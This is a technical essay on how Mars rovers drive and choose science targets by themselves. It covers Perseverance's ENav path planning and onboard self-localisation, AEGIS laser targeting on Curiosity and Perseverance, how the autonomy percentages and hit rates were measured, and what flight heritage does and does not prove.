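Perseverance had to collect samples from places far apart. Its engineers designed for a reference mission with 12 kilometres of driving in 85 sols, or 141 metres a sol, according to *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020). Curiosity had needed 1,187 sols to cover the same distance, and it drove more than 100 metres on only 18 of its first 2,500 sols.

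The old AutoNav was too slow to drive 141 metres in a sol. Curiosity averaged about 103 metres an hour in plain directed driving, 46 with visual odometry, and 11.3 with both visual odometry and hazard avoidance. At that last speed, 141 metres would take twelve and a half hours, and a rover rarely gets more than four hours of driving in a sol.

Curiosity's AutoNav also performed poorly among rocks. It rejected any position where a large rock lay inside the disc it used to represent the rover, even if the rock would have passed harmlessly between the wheels. Curiosity had mostly driven where rocks covered 7 per cent of the ground or less, but some of the landing sites considered for Perseverance had stretches where they covered 10 to 15 per cent. McHenry and colleagues found that the disc hampered AutoNav above 7 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance of finding a 100-metre path was close to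 zero. More successful drives on Curiosity would not have fixed either problem.

Perseverance's main computer is the same model as Curiosity's, and routine housekeeping uses about half its capacity. The engineers therefore added the Vision Compute Element, a second computer with a programmable chip that processes pictures quickly. It helped guide the landing, and since then it has measured distances in stereo pictures and done the calculations for visual odometry. The main computer still chooses the path, and if the second computer fails, it can process the pictures too, but much more slowly. Perseverance also has better cameras. One wide pair of pictures replaces the four pairs Curiosity takes at each step, gives about five times as many distance measurements, and saves the time Curiosity spends turning its mast.

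### How ENav chooses a path

The new path planner is called ENav (Enhanced Autonomous Navigation). *MLNav* (2022) outlines its cycle:

1. ENav makes a height map of the surrounding ground from stereo pictures.
2. It lists candidate paths and calculates a cost for each, according to how well it leads to the goal.
3. It sorts the list, with the lowest cost first.
4. It works down the list with a safety check called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation), which estimates how far the rover would tilt, how far its suspension would bend, and how close its belly would come to the ground. It rejects any path that might be unsafe.
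5. It stops once it has found at least one safe path and has made a set number of checks. It then takes the best safe path it has found.

Suppose there are 500 candidates and the set number of checks is 50. If paths 12 and 31 pass, ENav stops after the 50th check and picks one of them, although path 60 might have crossed smoother ground. If only path 480 passes, ENav has to run ACE 480 times. ACE uses most of ENav's computing time, so sorting the list better would save a lot of that time. A bad sorting method would make the rover slower or its route longer, but ACE would still reject the same paths.

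ENav also looks further ahead than its predecessor, up to 15 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), which summarises a paper on ENav by Toupet, Ono and colleagues. ENav considers each wheel separately, so the rover can straddle a rock, and it accounts for the keep-in and keep-out zones that drivers have drawn.

### How a cheap check rejects a safe path

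To calculate exactly how a six-wheeled rover would rest on uneven ground, software has to adjust the modeled positions of the wheels and joints repeatedly until they fit the surface. Doing this at short intervals along every path takes too much computation for the rover's computer. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) describes a method that calculates only the worst case instead.

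A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect. A path would take the rover over a rock 40 centimetres high, with wheels on either side. The rover's belly sits 60 centimetres above level ground and must clear the rock by at least 10 centimetres. The ground under the wheels is uneven, ranging from 5 centimetres above level to 15 centimetres below.

- **The cheap check** assumes that the wheels on both sides rest at the lowest point, 15 centimetres down. The belly would then be 45 centimetres up and would clear the rock by only 5 centimetres, so the check rejects the path.
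- **The full check** works out where the wheels would settle. They are too wide to drop into the deepest cracks, and they come to rest 2 centimetres down on the left and 8 on the right. The middle of the belly sinks by 5 centimetres, to 55, and clears the rock by 15. The path is safe.

The quick check can reject a safe path, but if the map is accurate, it can't approve one where the rover's belly would hit the ground. A wheel standing on the mapped surface can't be lower than the lowest point beneath it, so the belly can't be lower than the check assumes. In soft sand, however, a wheel sinks below the surface that the cameras measured, and the calculation no longer holds.

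This caution can lengthen the rover's route or leave it without one. Rankin and colleagues report that ENav's conservative checks can stop the rover from making progress among dense rocks or where the map has gaps.

### Planning while driving

Perseverance plans its next step while driving the current one, whereas Curiosity stops between steps to take and process pictures. Perseverance's wheels are no faster than Curiosity's, and at their top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, a typical one-metre step takes about 24 seconds. McHenry and colleagues estimate that Perseverance would travel less than half as fast if it did not plan while driving.

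The drawback is that ENav plans with slightly old information. While the rover drives its tenth metre, ENav chooses the path for the eleventh, using a map whose newest pictures were taken at the start of the ninth. It also has to predict where the rover will be at the end of the tenth metre, and wheel slip can make that prediction wrong. ENav therefore waits for the latest visual odometry result before choosing a move, and checks the move again from the rover's updated position just before the rover makes it.

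Up to December 2025, Perseverance averaged 92.7 metres an hour when AutoNav chose the path and 82.5 when people did, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). AutoNav may not be faster over the same ground, since the human drivers probably kept many of the awkward manoeuvres, but using it no longer meant giving up most of a day's distance.

### From commissioning to routine

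Before the project began, engineers had tried an early version of the image-processing chip on JPL's ground copy of Curiosity. They later tested AutoNav on OPTIMISM, Perseverance's twin on Earth, in an outdoor yard of rocks and sand. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software for seven years, sometimes thought the obstacles there were excessive, until he saw a boulder field that Perseverance had to cross in 2023.

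The team spent Perseverance's first 98 sols on Mars checking the health of the rover and of Ingenuity, the helicopter it carried. AutoNav's share of the driving then grew within weeks. On sol 200, Perseverance drove 175 metres, and NASA records that AutoNav chose the path for all but the first 8, which the rover used to build its first map. In February 2022, the rover covered 510 metres over three sols without new instructions.

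That March, the scientists wanted to reach an ancient river delta 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, beyond a field of sand ripples. The planners chose a 4.8-kilometre route around the field. AutoNav had already worked on similar ground, and the planners expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres a sol on this route, compared with less than 50 on many sols among the ripples. The rover drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, and AutoNav chose the path for 94.8 per cent of the distance. That share was so high partly because the planners had picked a route that suited the software and the scientists had agreed to make very few requests along the way.

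AutoNav stopped one of the 24 drives because it could not find a safe path, which the drivers had expected. Another drive ended when a previously unknown bug made the rover's software restart, and the rover entered safe mode. Four sols of driving were lost to the recovery.

On each of the last three sols, the drivers extended the route without knowing where the rover had stopped. Each new set of commands repeated the earlier legs and added more, and the rover tracked which leg it was on, so it could continue from wherever it was. It covered 699.9 metres, which Verma and colleagues call the greatest distance driven "without human review". That is slightly overstated, because an analyst had assessed the first of the three drives, though not the second, before the team sent the final extension. Even so, no drivers of earlier rovers are recorded as having approved a drive without knowing its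 starting point.

### What the percentages count

According to the best-known figure, from Verma and colleagues (2023), Perseverance used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) changed the wording to "execute or evaluate", which suggests that the figure includes ground the software examined without choosing the path.

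The gap between how much ground AutoNav evaluated and how much it steered over has barely changed since September 2024. Maimone and colleagues report that AutoNav had steered for 75.3 per cent of the distance by sol 1,710, but their text still puts autonomous driving at over 90 per cent. For nearly all of the difference, the rover must have mapped the ground without AutoNav steering. This amounts to shadow operation over about 6 kilometres, although its main use was probably to have a map ready for when AutoNav took over.

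| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First Martian year | 88% of 17.7 km | Ground AutoNav evaluated, whether or not it steered |
| Sols 379–409 (2022) | 94.8% of 5.1 km | AutoNav steering |
| To sol 1,312 (October 2024) | About 90% | Probably ground AutoNav evaluated |
| Sol 1,540 (June 2025) | 98% of 411.7 m | AutoNav steering |
| To sol 1,710 (December 2025) | 75.3% of 42.3 km | AutoNav steering |

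The last total is commanded distance, which may explain why it is higher than JPL's public count. JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover completed a marathon, 42.195 kilometres, only in June 2026. According to a later JPL headline, the rover holds the record for total distance driven on another world, which Opportunity had held with 45.2 kilometres.

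Robotics Center's comparison of about 90 per cent for Perseverance with 6.2 per cent for Curiosity therefore probably mixes two measures. Curiosity's engineers counted the distance it drove in AutoNav mode, and the matching figure for Perseverance is 75 per cent. This hardly changes the conclusion, since Perseverance's share is still at least twelve times Curiosity's.

Percentages also don't measure how much AutoNav had to decide. Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, the boulder field that changed Del Sesto's mind, between 26 June and 31 July 2023. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the planned route was 520 metres long but the rover drove 759. Much of the extra distance came from steering around rocks not visible in orbital images, so the planners could not have drawn that path beforehand. The crossing took six sols of autonomous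 driving, excluding sols set aside for science. Del Sesto estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more sols of driving.

The longest drive in one sol, 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. AutoNav steered for 403 metres of it. The drive was also this long because people arranged for the rover to start as soon as its motors were warm and to continue until the Sun was almost low enough to shine into its cameras.

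### Redesign or experience

AutoNav's share of driving stayed low for years on the earlier rovers but passed half within seven months of Perseverance's landing, before the new software could have built up much of a record. This timing suggests that the increase came from the redesign. AutoNav had slowed the earlier rovers, which made drivers reluctant to use it, and engineers removed that slowdown because the mission plan required it.

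Experience with earlier rovers still helped the engineers see what to fix, including Curiosity's vulnerable wheels, which they replaced with a sturdier design. AutoNav's first year on Mars also gave the planners a reason to choose the longer route to the delta. But experience mostly helped people judge where the new system would work, and had not led them to use the old one more.

### Steeper ground

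From 20 March to 24 May 2024, Perseverance could not use AutoNav. When the rover landed, its engineers had set ENav to reject slopes steeper than 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand dunes on Earth. This limit had allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor, but the rover had now reached steeper, rockier ground, and people had to choose every path.

In April, the team formed a group called the AutoNav Roundtable to widen AutoNav's limits. Its members changed command sequences, raised settings such as the maximum tilt after running many randomised simulations, and proposed software changes. That autumn, Perseverance began to climb the crater rim and became the first Mars rover to try slopes above 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. On one loose slope, the drivers also let it continue with AutoNav after it had slipped by more than 50 per cent. This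 was staged expansion in the strict sense, because the team studied particular limits and then loosened them on a system that already had a record on Mars.

AutoNav also could not assess how slippery the new slopes were. The first climb looked easy because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that both rovers had crossed before, but the soil gave so little grip that many drives stopped early. The drivers found a way up by heading for an area of exposed rock and by driving across the slope and backwards.

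The software changes took longer to arrive. Engineers had taken wheel motors from OPTIMISM for durability tests, so it could not drive when testing of the new version began in November 2024. It drove again in March 2025, with its middle wheels rolling freely. To avoid delaying the whole release, managers required tests before the upload only for the driving changes that could not be switched off. Perseverance started using the new version in August 2025 with the other new driving features disabled, and the team enables each one only after testing it. ASE's early 2005 release did not keep new features disabled until they were tested, and an untested interaction in one of them stopped the planner. Perseverance's method slows the rollout, however, and testing was still unfinished when Maimone and colleagues wrote their account, partly because 25 people had left the operations team.

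### Waypoints from a generative model

Even in AutoNav mode, people normally choose the waypoints, the intermediate goals along a route, and place them up to about 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, a generative model chose them instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic that can interpret pictures, examined images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground.
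2. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.
3. JPL's engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables.
4. They sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The model did not control the rover during the drives. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths across its own height map, as it would if people had chosen the waypoints. AutoNav could steer around a rock that the model had missed.

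These drives therefore did not widen onboard decision authority. The model ran on Earth, and its route had no effect until the engineers had checked the commands and sent them. The model did planning that people on the ground had done before, much as a program on the ground began picking EO-1's targets in February 2004.

A model's errors in classifying terrain could still affect safety, because drivers normally mark the sand that AutoNav can't recognise. If a model classified soft sand as firm ground, AutoNav would probably not correct the error, and a simulation that assumed firm ground would not reveal it. The rover would then depend on its slip checks. Two successful drives are too few to show how often this might happen.

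### Finding its own position

By 2023, AutoNav could drive further than the rover could accurately track its position, because small errors in visual odometry add up. Over sols 717 to 719, Perseverance drove 655.8 metres without help, and the uncertainty in its position grew from zero to 32.9 metres, about 5 per cent of the distance.

As uncertainty about the rover's position grows, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. Suppose drivers have marked two craters 50 metres apart as keep-out zones. If the uncertainty grows by 5 centimetres for every metre driven, it reaches 25 metres after 500 metres, and the two enlarged zones meet. Something similar happened in 2022, when the rover stopped between two crater rims after 470 metres, as the drivers had expected. People then had to match its pictures to a map from orbit and tell it where it was. The need for this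 help had limited autonomous plans to three sols.

In February 2026, Perseverance began to work out its location on its own. It takes five pairs of pictures, converts them into a view from above, and compares this view with an orbital map stored on board. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) states that the calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres.

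It runs on a commercial phone processor that the rover had used to communicate with Ingenuity. The processor is far faster than the rover's main computers but isn't hardened against radiation, and some of its memory has become unreliable. The team added several safeguards:

- Before using the method on Mars, they tested it on data from 264 earlier stops. It found the correct position every time.
- They block off the parts of memory that are known to be faulty.
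- The processor repeats the calculation, and a main computer accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

The last safeguard was useful on 2 February, when the team first ran the method in regular operations, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same position, and the rover adopted it. On 16 February, the rover needed only two runs.

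Repeating the calculation protects against random memory errors but not against a mistake in the method. If a stretch of ground resembled the wrong part of the map, every run could give the same wrong answer. The 264 earlier stops are better evidence about such mistakes. Because there were no failures among them, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 88, provided that future ground is similar.

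Accepting a wrong position could be worse than being unsure of the right one. When the rover is unsure of its position, it enlarges the keep-out zones and eventually stops. If it accepted a wrong position, it would return the zones to nearly their original size but in the wrong places, and might drive into sand that people had told it to avoid, though AutoNav would still detect rocks and steep slopes.

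Unlike the model-planned drives, this widened onboard authority. The rover can now make a judgement that people used to make before letting it continue, so it can act for longer before anyone looks at the results. JPL describes the distance it could cover as "potentially unlimited". For now, people still set a boundary, because the rover can find its position only on a map they have sent. The map for the first runs covered about one square kilometre.

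## AEGIS: choosing what to photograph and what to fire a laser at

AEGIS usually runs after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen where the rover has stopped. The laser of Curiosity's ChemCam instrument measures a spot at most about half a millimetre wide, so it has to be aimed at a specific rock. AEGIS could choose an uninteresting rock or aim the laser at the rover itself, and engineers guarded against these two mistakes in very different ways.

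### From outlines to a ranked list

Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, describe the version for Curiosity. It works in six steps:

1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, pointed in a direction that people have chosen.
2. A program called Rockster looks for closed outlines. It finds lines where the brightness changes sharply, breaks them into fairly straight pieces, joins pieces whose ends lie close together, and fills in the background to separate the enclosed shapes.
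3. AEGIS measures each shape's brightness, size, elongation, raggedness and distance.
4. It removes shapes that fail a filter. They may be too small, beyond the laser's usual seven-metre range, or partly on the rover's own body.
5. It scores the remaining shapes against a profile set by scientists, and ranks them.
6. It points the instrument at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the winning outline. If the plan allows several targets, it continues down the list.

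Rockster finds outlines, which may belong to boulders, patches of bedrock, small craters or wheel tracks. Bedrock often lies level with the soil around it, so a program that relied on height would miss it, but Rockster can find it because it usually differs from the soil in brightness. Engineers normally set Rockster to report fewer false rocks even though it then misses some real ones, which makes sense because AEGIS needs only a few good targets.

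The score is a weighted sum:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a measured property. Each α is +1 if the scientists want a high value and −1 if they want a low one. Each β is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the property matters.

Suppose scientists want bright targets and, less urgently, large ones. They give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5. In this invented scene, both properties run from 0 to 1:

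| Outline | Brightness | Size | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab of bedrock | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 m | 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10 |
| Patch of pale soil | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 m | 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95 |
| Dark boulder | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5 m | 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 |
| Larger slab | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 m | Removed: too far away |
| Pale pebble | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3 m | Removed: too small |

AEGIS picks the nearer slab. If the scientists had asked for dark targets instead, the boulder would have scored highest, at 0.15, against −0.25 for the soil and −0.50 for the slab. If they want bright targets but a shadow dims the slab to 0.5, the slab's score falls to 0.80 and AEGIS fires the laser at the soil. The calculation is correct in every case, but a target's brightness in an image depends on the light as well as on the rock.

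On Curiosity, the whole process takes four to eight minutes, including taking the picture, according to *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* by Francis, Estlin and colleagues.

### Correcting an aim that people chose

AEGIS has a second mode, in which people choose the target and the software only refines the aim. Scientists often want to measure mineral veins, which Francis and Estlin describe as frequently less than 5 millimetres wide. The rover's mast can point only to within about 2 milliradians, or 2 millimetres per metre of distance, so at three metres the error may be 6 millimetres, enough to miss the vein.

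In this mode, the rover first aims ChemCam where people told it to and takes a close-up through the instrument's telescope. AEGIS then finds the vein in the close-up and shifts the aim by a few milliradians, which adds about a minute and a half to the observation. The engineers call this "pointing insurance".

The mode involves very little decision authority, because scientists have already chosen the feature and can see in later pictures whether the laser hit it. They used it only twice in AEGIS's first year on Curiosity, according to NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), and Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* reports that both shots would otherwise have missed. The engineers can chain the two modes, so that AEGIS picks a rock in a wide picture and then a feature in a close-up of that rock. Nearly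 all of AEGIS's record comes from choosing rocks.

### A camera on Opportunity

Opportunity was the first rover to use AEGIS, and there the software could only choose what to photograph. A bad choice wasted a colour picture and the energy, memory and radio time spent on it. AEGIS had no laser to control on Opportunity, so its limits mostly protected the rover's computer and schedule. It had to run in 4 megabytes of memory, and it stopped if it reached a time limit set by operators. It was also cleared from memory whenever the computer shut down, several times a sol, so operators had to reload it each time they wanted it to choose a target.

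Engineers tested AEGIS thoroughly, even though it would only point a camera. *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues) lists 348 automated tests of individual functions, three code reviews, and trials on a complete test rover in an indoor sandbox. The engineers also ran AEGIS on 246 pictures that Spirit and Opportunity had taken of many kinds of terrain, and adjusted its settings until they were satisfied with the result for each picture. A review board examined the tests before approving the upload in December 2009.

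On Mars, the team checked the parts of AEGIS in steps and first ran them all together in March 2010. The profile specified large, dark rocks, and the engineers judged that all ten top-ranked targets fitted it. Estlin and colleagues describe no trial in which scientists chose their own target from the same new picture as AEGIS and compared the two choices before the camera moved. The closest check was the engineers' review of results from the 246 old pictures.

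In ten of the first 16 logged runs, all or nearly all of the targets AEGIS reported were loose rocks or bedrock, although earlier driving faults prevented the follow-up picture in two of those runs. Two other runs correctly found no targets in a scene of bare soil, and one ran out of time. In the remaining three, AEGIS chose the wrong top target: a wheel track, cables on the rover's deck, and a speck near the horizon.

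All three mistakes happened in scenes with no significant rocks. AEGIS always ranks some candidate first, however poor, unless its filters reject them all. The cables passed the filters because they stuck out slightly beyond the area of the picture that the software masked as rover deck. The speck passed because operators had allowed very small targets. The engineers lost little more than a few pictures, and they then changed the settings.

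The cables would have been a worrying mistake if the instrument had been a laser.

### A laser on Curiosity

ChemCam made more damaging mistakes possible, because AEGIS could now aim a laser at the rover or a telescope at the Sun. Even a target on the ground can be unsafe if the Sun is low in the sky behind it. AEGIS therefore rules out any target on or too near the rover, and any target too close to the Sun's position in the sky.

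After testing AEGIS on Curiosity's twin at JPL, engineers installed it on Curiosity in October 2015. In the first checkouts on Mars, the software processed pictures and selected targets, and the team let it use the laser last. By sol 1187, about two months after the upload, ChemCam was measuring targets that AEGIS had picked, without waiting for anyone on Earth.

The early checkouts were close to shadow operation, which suited AEGIS better than it had suited CASPER or AutoNav. Choosing a rock doesn't change the scene, so before any laser fired, the team could inspect AEGIS's choices in the same images the software had used. A wrong choice also doesn't distort the next one, because the next drive supplies a new scene. The team's accounts don't give a score for how well the software's choices matched those of scientists choosing independently.

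The checkouts finished in February 2016, and routine use began that May, after the scientists and operators had been trained. Part of the delay was due to scheduling rather than caution. Time on Mars was scarce, so the team had to fit its trials around a long-planned study of sand dunes.

### More measurements on Perseverance

Perseverance's team introduced AEGIS in three steps. The trials began in March 2022, after SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam, had been firing for a year at rocks chosen by people. At first, according to NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*, AEGIS could point SuperCam and take close-up pictures but could not fire the laser. The team used the pictures to see what the laser would have hit, and adjusted several settings. On 18 May, AEGIS fired the laser for the first time, at two rocks.

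That version had standard settings that planners could not change. The next version, in February 2023, let them adjust how AEGIS chose and measured targets. NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade* adds that AEGIS could also now use SuperCam's infrared spectrometer, measure up to five rocks at a stop, and choose rocks in front of the rover as well as on its right. The expansion came in stages, but the later steps mainly extended a decision the software was already making.

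*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of safety limits on Perseverance. The laser is strong enough to leave small pits in the rover's titanium calibration target, and it typically fires 300 times at each rock. AEGIS uses the current positions of the arm and suspension to exclude any target that would put the rover in the beam. Separately, the rover's flight software checks every command, whether it comes from AEGIS or from people. It blocks the laser from firing if the beam would cross the rover or a safety margin around it, and it blocks changes to the telescope's focus while the telescope points too near the Sun.

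AEGIS's own check mainly prevents lost observations. If AEGIS picked a forbidden rock, the flight software would block the measurement and the rover would get no data. AEGIS instead removes that rock from the list before choosing, so it can measure the next best one.

A target can also become unsafe after AEGIS has chosen it, for example if the arm moves into the beam's path. The software therefore cancels a target if the arm or wheels have moved since AEGIS chose it. Planners try to avoid scheduling such movements between target selection and the measurement, because the measurement is lost if the target is cancelled.

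According to NASA JPL's project page, no action by AEGIS on Perseverance has triggered the flight software's protections. This is good evidence that AEGIS's own checks work, but it also means that those protections haven't been tested on Mars against an unsafe action by AEGIS. The checks and the protections may not be fully independent, since both rely on the arm's measured position, and a wrong reading could cause both to fail.

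Other failures led only to lost observations. After one AutoNav drive, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and the Sun in the picture. AEGIS found very few shapes and could not measure their distances well enough, so it selected nothing. For the rest of that series of drives, the team pointed the camera away from the west. Where rocks are few, small or dark, the usual profile sometimes picks pale soil between them, as in the invented example above. Francis and colleagues report that this happens in a small minority of cases.

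### What the 93 per cent measured

Francis and colleagues published an evaluation of AEGIS's first year on Curiosity in *Science Robotics* in 2017. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017) reprints the abstract. The researchers evaluated AEGIS during ordinary use, as the rover drove 2.5 kilometres over new terrain, by counting how often it targeted bedrock, the material the scientists most wanted. It did so more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent expected without it. Every observation produced usable chemical data.

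*With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* reports 54 uses between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017. Two of these were the corrections of people's aim, so about 52 involved choosing a rock. The sample is modest, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 24 and 93 per cent.

The 24 per cent figure is an estimate for "blind" targeting, which Curiosity's team had used before AEGIS. The rover pointed ChemCam at a fixed angle after a drive and measured whatever was there. Raymond Francis, who led the engineering of AEGIS on Curiosity, said that half of these shots hit soil. The comparison shows that AEGIS hits the requested material far more often than pointing at a fixed angle does. This was the right comparison for the mission because no scientist could have chosen a target in those hours, so the only alternatives to AEGIS were a blind shot or no shot.

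Popular Science reported that AEGIS picks the same target as a human 93 per cent of the time, but the abstract makes no such claim. The figure does not compare AEGIS with a scientist choosing freely. Suppose a picture shows 12 slabs of bedrock, and a geologist would choose the one with an odd layer running through it. Any slab AEGIS picks counts as a hit. If it picked among them at random, its hit rate would be 100 per cent, but it would agree with the geologist one time in 12.

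To compare AEGIS with scientists, researchers would have to give several scientists the same navigation image and a few minutes to choose a target, without showing them the software's choice. They would also have to measure how often the scientists agreed with each other, because two geologists may well want different rocks. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls for an explicit objective and a meaningful baseline before anyone credits a system with scientific decisions. The 2017 evaluation has both, but its objective was to find a type of material, which is only part of what a geologist does when choosing a rock.

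AEGIS continued to perform fairly well over a longer period. According to NASA JPL's project page, it picked the preferred target more than 86 per cent of the time from sol 1343 to sol 2830, about four years, compared with less than 20 per cent expected from blind targeting. The blind-targeting figure is lower than before, which suggests that the preferred material had become harder to find. This may explain some of AEGIS's drop from 93 per cent.

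### Nearly 900 targets

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. On Curiosity, that averages about one target every six sols over ten years, so the software supplemented the scientists' choices and was far from replacing them.

On Perseverance, AEGIS has sometimes chosen a much larger share of the targets. Between sols 1092 and 1175, the rover drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, which left scientists less time for measurements. Planners included AEGIS in 45 of their 48 plans, and it chose half of the 112 rock targets that SuperCam measured with its laser. People chose the rest. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target.

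According to the evaluation, ChemCam fired 256 laser shots per sol before AEGIS and 327 after, a rise of 28 per cent. The project page gives 255 and 311, a rise of 22 per cent. Both compare different periods, so changes in the rover's work may account for part of the increase. It is still fairly clear how AEGIS raised the number, since it made measurements at times when the rover could not otherwise have made targeted ones.

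Several measurements turned out to be important. On sol 1612, a target AEGIS chose for Curiosity had the highest concentration of chlorine ChemCam had ever measured. Fifty sols later, another had unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron. The scientists followed up on both. On Perseverance, the target from sol 910 was the first silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system detected in Jezero Crater.

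These finds are better evidence of the value of extra measurements than of the software's judgement. AEGIS ranks rocks by their appearance and has no information about their chemistry until the laser has fired, so it did not choose the sol 1612 rock for its chlorine. A blind shot might have hit the same rock, but AEGIS made the extra measurements much more likely to hit rocks.

### Who decides what is interesting

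The scientists set the profile, and planners choose which direction to photograph and the number of laser points. *Space AI* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement "conservative autonomy" and describes AEGIS as a bounded extension of the science plan, with the geologists still in charge of it.

Francis and colleagues report that scientists can use one profile for long periods, and that the usual one on Perseverance favours pale bedrock. Planners mostly just choose the camera direction and confirm a few settings. AEGIS therefore takes little work to use, which helps explain why they include it after most drives unless energy is short or another activity needs the time. Reusing a profile also means that AEGIS may select rocks for months according to a preference that nobody has reconsidered much.

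A standing preference for one kind of rock can bias the science even when each measurement is good. Francis and Estlin mention studies that use the many AEGIS measurements to work out how much the rocks vary along the route. If half the bedrock in an area is pale and half is dark, but AEGIS measures 18 pale slabs and 2 dark ones, the average would badly misrepresent the area. Scientists can correct for this because they know the profile and still have the pictures, including the rocks AEGIS passed over, whereas they had no way to check the data EO-1 deleted.

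AEGIS's choices also influence what people do next, because its data sometimes reach Earth in time for the next planning session. If a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has already measured one, the scientists may focus on the other two. In one case, measurements of rocks AEGIS had chosen showed that the rocks at a site lacked the chemistry Perseverance's team was looking for, and the team decided, partly on that basis, to move on without taking a sample.

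### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

AEGIS's hit rate is by itself little evidence for granting riskier kinds of authority, because a poor target uses up only minutes. Suppose AEGIS picks the wrong material ten times in 100. The mission gets ten measurements of soil or ordinary rock, taken in time it would probably have wasted anyway, and scientists can choose a better target on the next sol if the rover is still there. If the same software chose which rocks to drill with the same hit rate, a tenth of the rover's limited supply of sample tubes would hold the wrong material. Permission to choose drilling targets would therefore be harder to defend, even though the software was just as good.

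Because a poor choice of target did little harm, it was easy to give AEGIS authority. The team could try it in real use, find out that it sometimes picked cables or pale soil, and change a setting. AEGIS was also an extra capability, which *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover* lists among those that emerged after the instruments had been designed. If it had failed, Curiosity's scientists could have gone back to choosing every target themselves and lost only the additional data.

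The objection is weaker for the laser, because a badly aimed shot could do permanent damage. But the engineers dealt with that danger through separate checks on the beam's path, ground tests, and early trials without the laser. AEGIS's good record of choosing rocks did not make the laser safe to hand over, because a program could recognise bedrock perfectly and still fire at a slab with the rover's arm in front of it.

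AEGIS's record in use could not have replaced those checks. The flight software raised no alarm over 293 targets on Perseverance. If each target carries the same independent risk, we can be 95 per cent confident that AEGIS would trigger an alarm less than about once in 98 targets. That would be an excellent failure rate for choosing rocks, but far too high for hitting the rover if there were no other safeguards.

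AEGIS made good choices for years, but it was not then given much riskier ones to make. In their account of Opportunity, Estlin and colleagues suggested that AEGIS might one day choose targets for instruments on a rover's arm, which have to come close to the rock. The applications JPL listed in 2026 were still all for cameras and spectrometers on the mast, which work from a distance.

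## What flight heritage proves

Flight heritage is a record of earlier use in space, offered as a reason to trust a system or its successor. Engineers often give it as a list of missions. A slide by JPL (2023), for example, lists the three Mars missions that have used AEGIS as its "mission heritage". The list omits that AEGIS controlled only a camera on the first mission and a laser on the other two. The value of such a list depends on what the later mission took from the earlier one.

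### Code, design, experience and willingness

An earlier mission's record counts directly only when the new mission runs the same code under similar conditions. If a team writes new code for an inherited design, such as a planner with a layer below it that checks commands, the earlier mission shows that the approach can work, but the new code will have new mistakes. A team can also bring experience, including knowledge of what went wrong last time and what to test. Managers may also be more willing to approve a kind of system that has already flown. Their willingness often decides whether software flies, but it results from a good record and is not further evidence that the software works.

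ASE's engineers badly wanted future missions to fly their software. JPL had named a technical risk in validating it, that ASE might lose the satellite, and a cultural risk, that nobody would use it afterwards. The engineers argued that no future manager "would ever consider flying this autonomy software" unless it had proved itself in flight, and this was their main stated reason for going so far beyond their success criteria. By August 2005, ASE had taken about 540 times as many additional pictures as the criteria required. The team also planned lectures, lunch seminars and magazine articles, so it evidently did not expect the flight record alone to persuade people.

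### The planner's descendants

ASE began as software for TechSat-21, a US Air Force mission to fly three satellites in formation. The Air Force cancelled the mission before launch, so ASE had no flight record from it when the engineers moved the software to EO-1, which was already in orbit. According to Sherwood and colleagues, the code for the planner, CASPER, was already written and there was no money for major changes. The team therefore wrote a small new model of the spacecraft, with only a handful of resources for CASPER to track.

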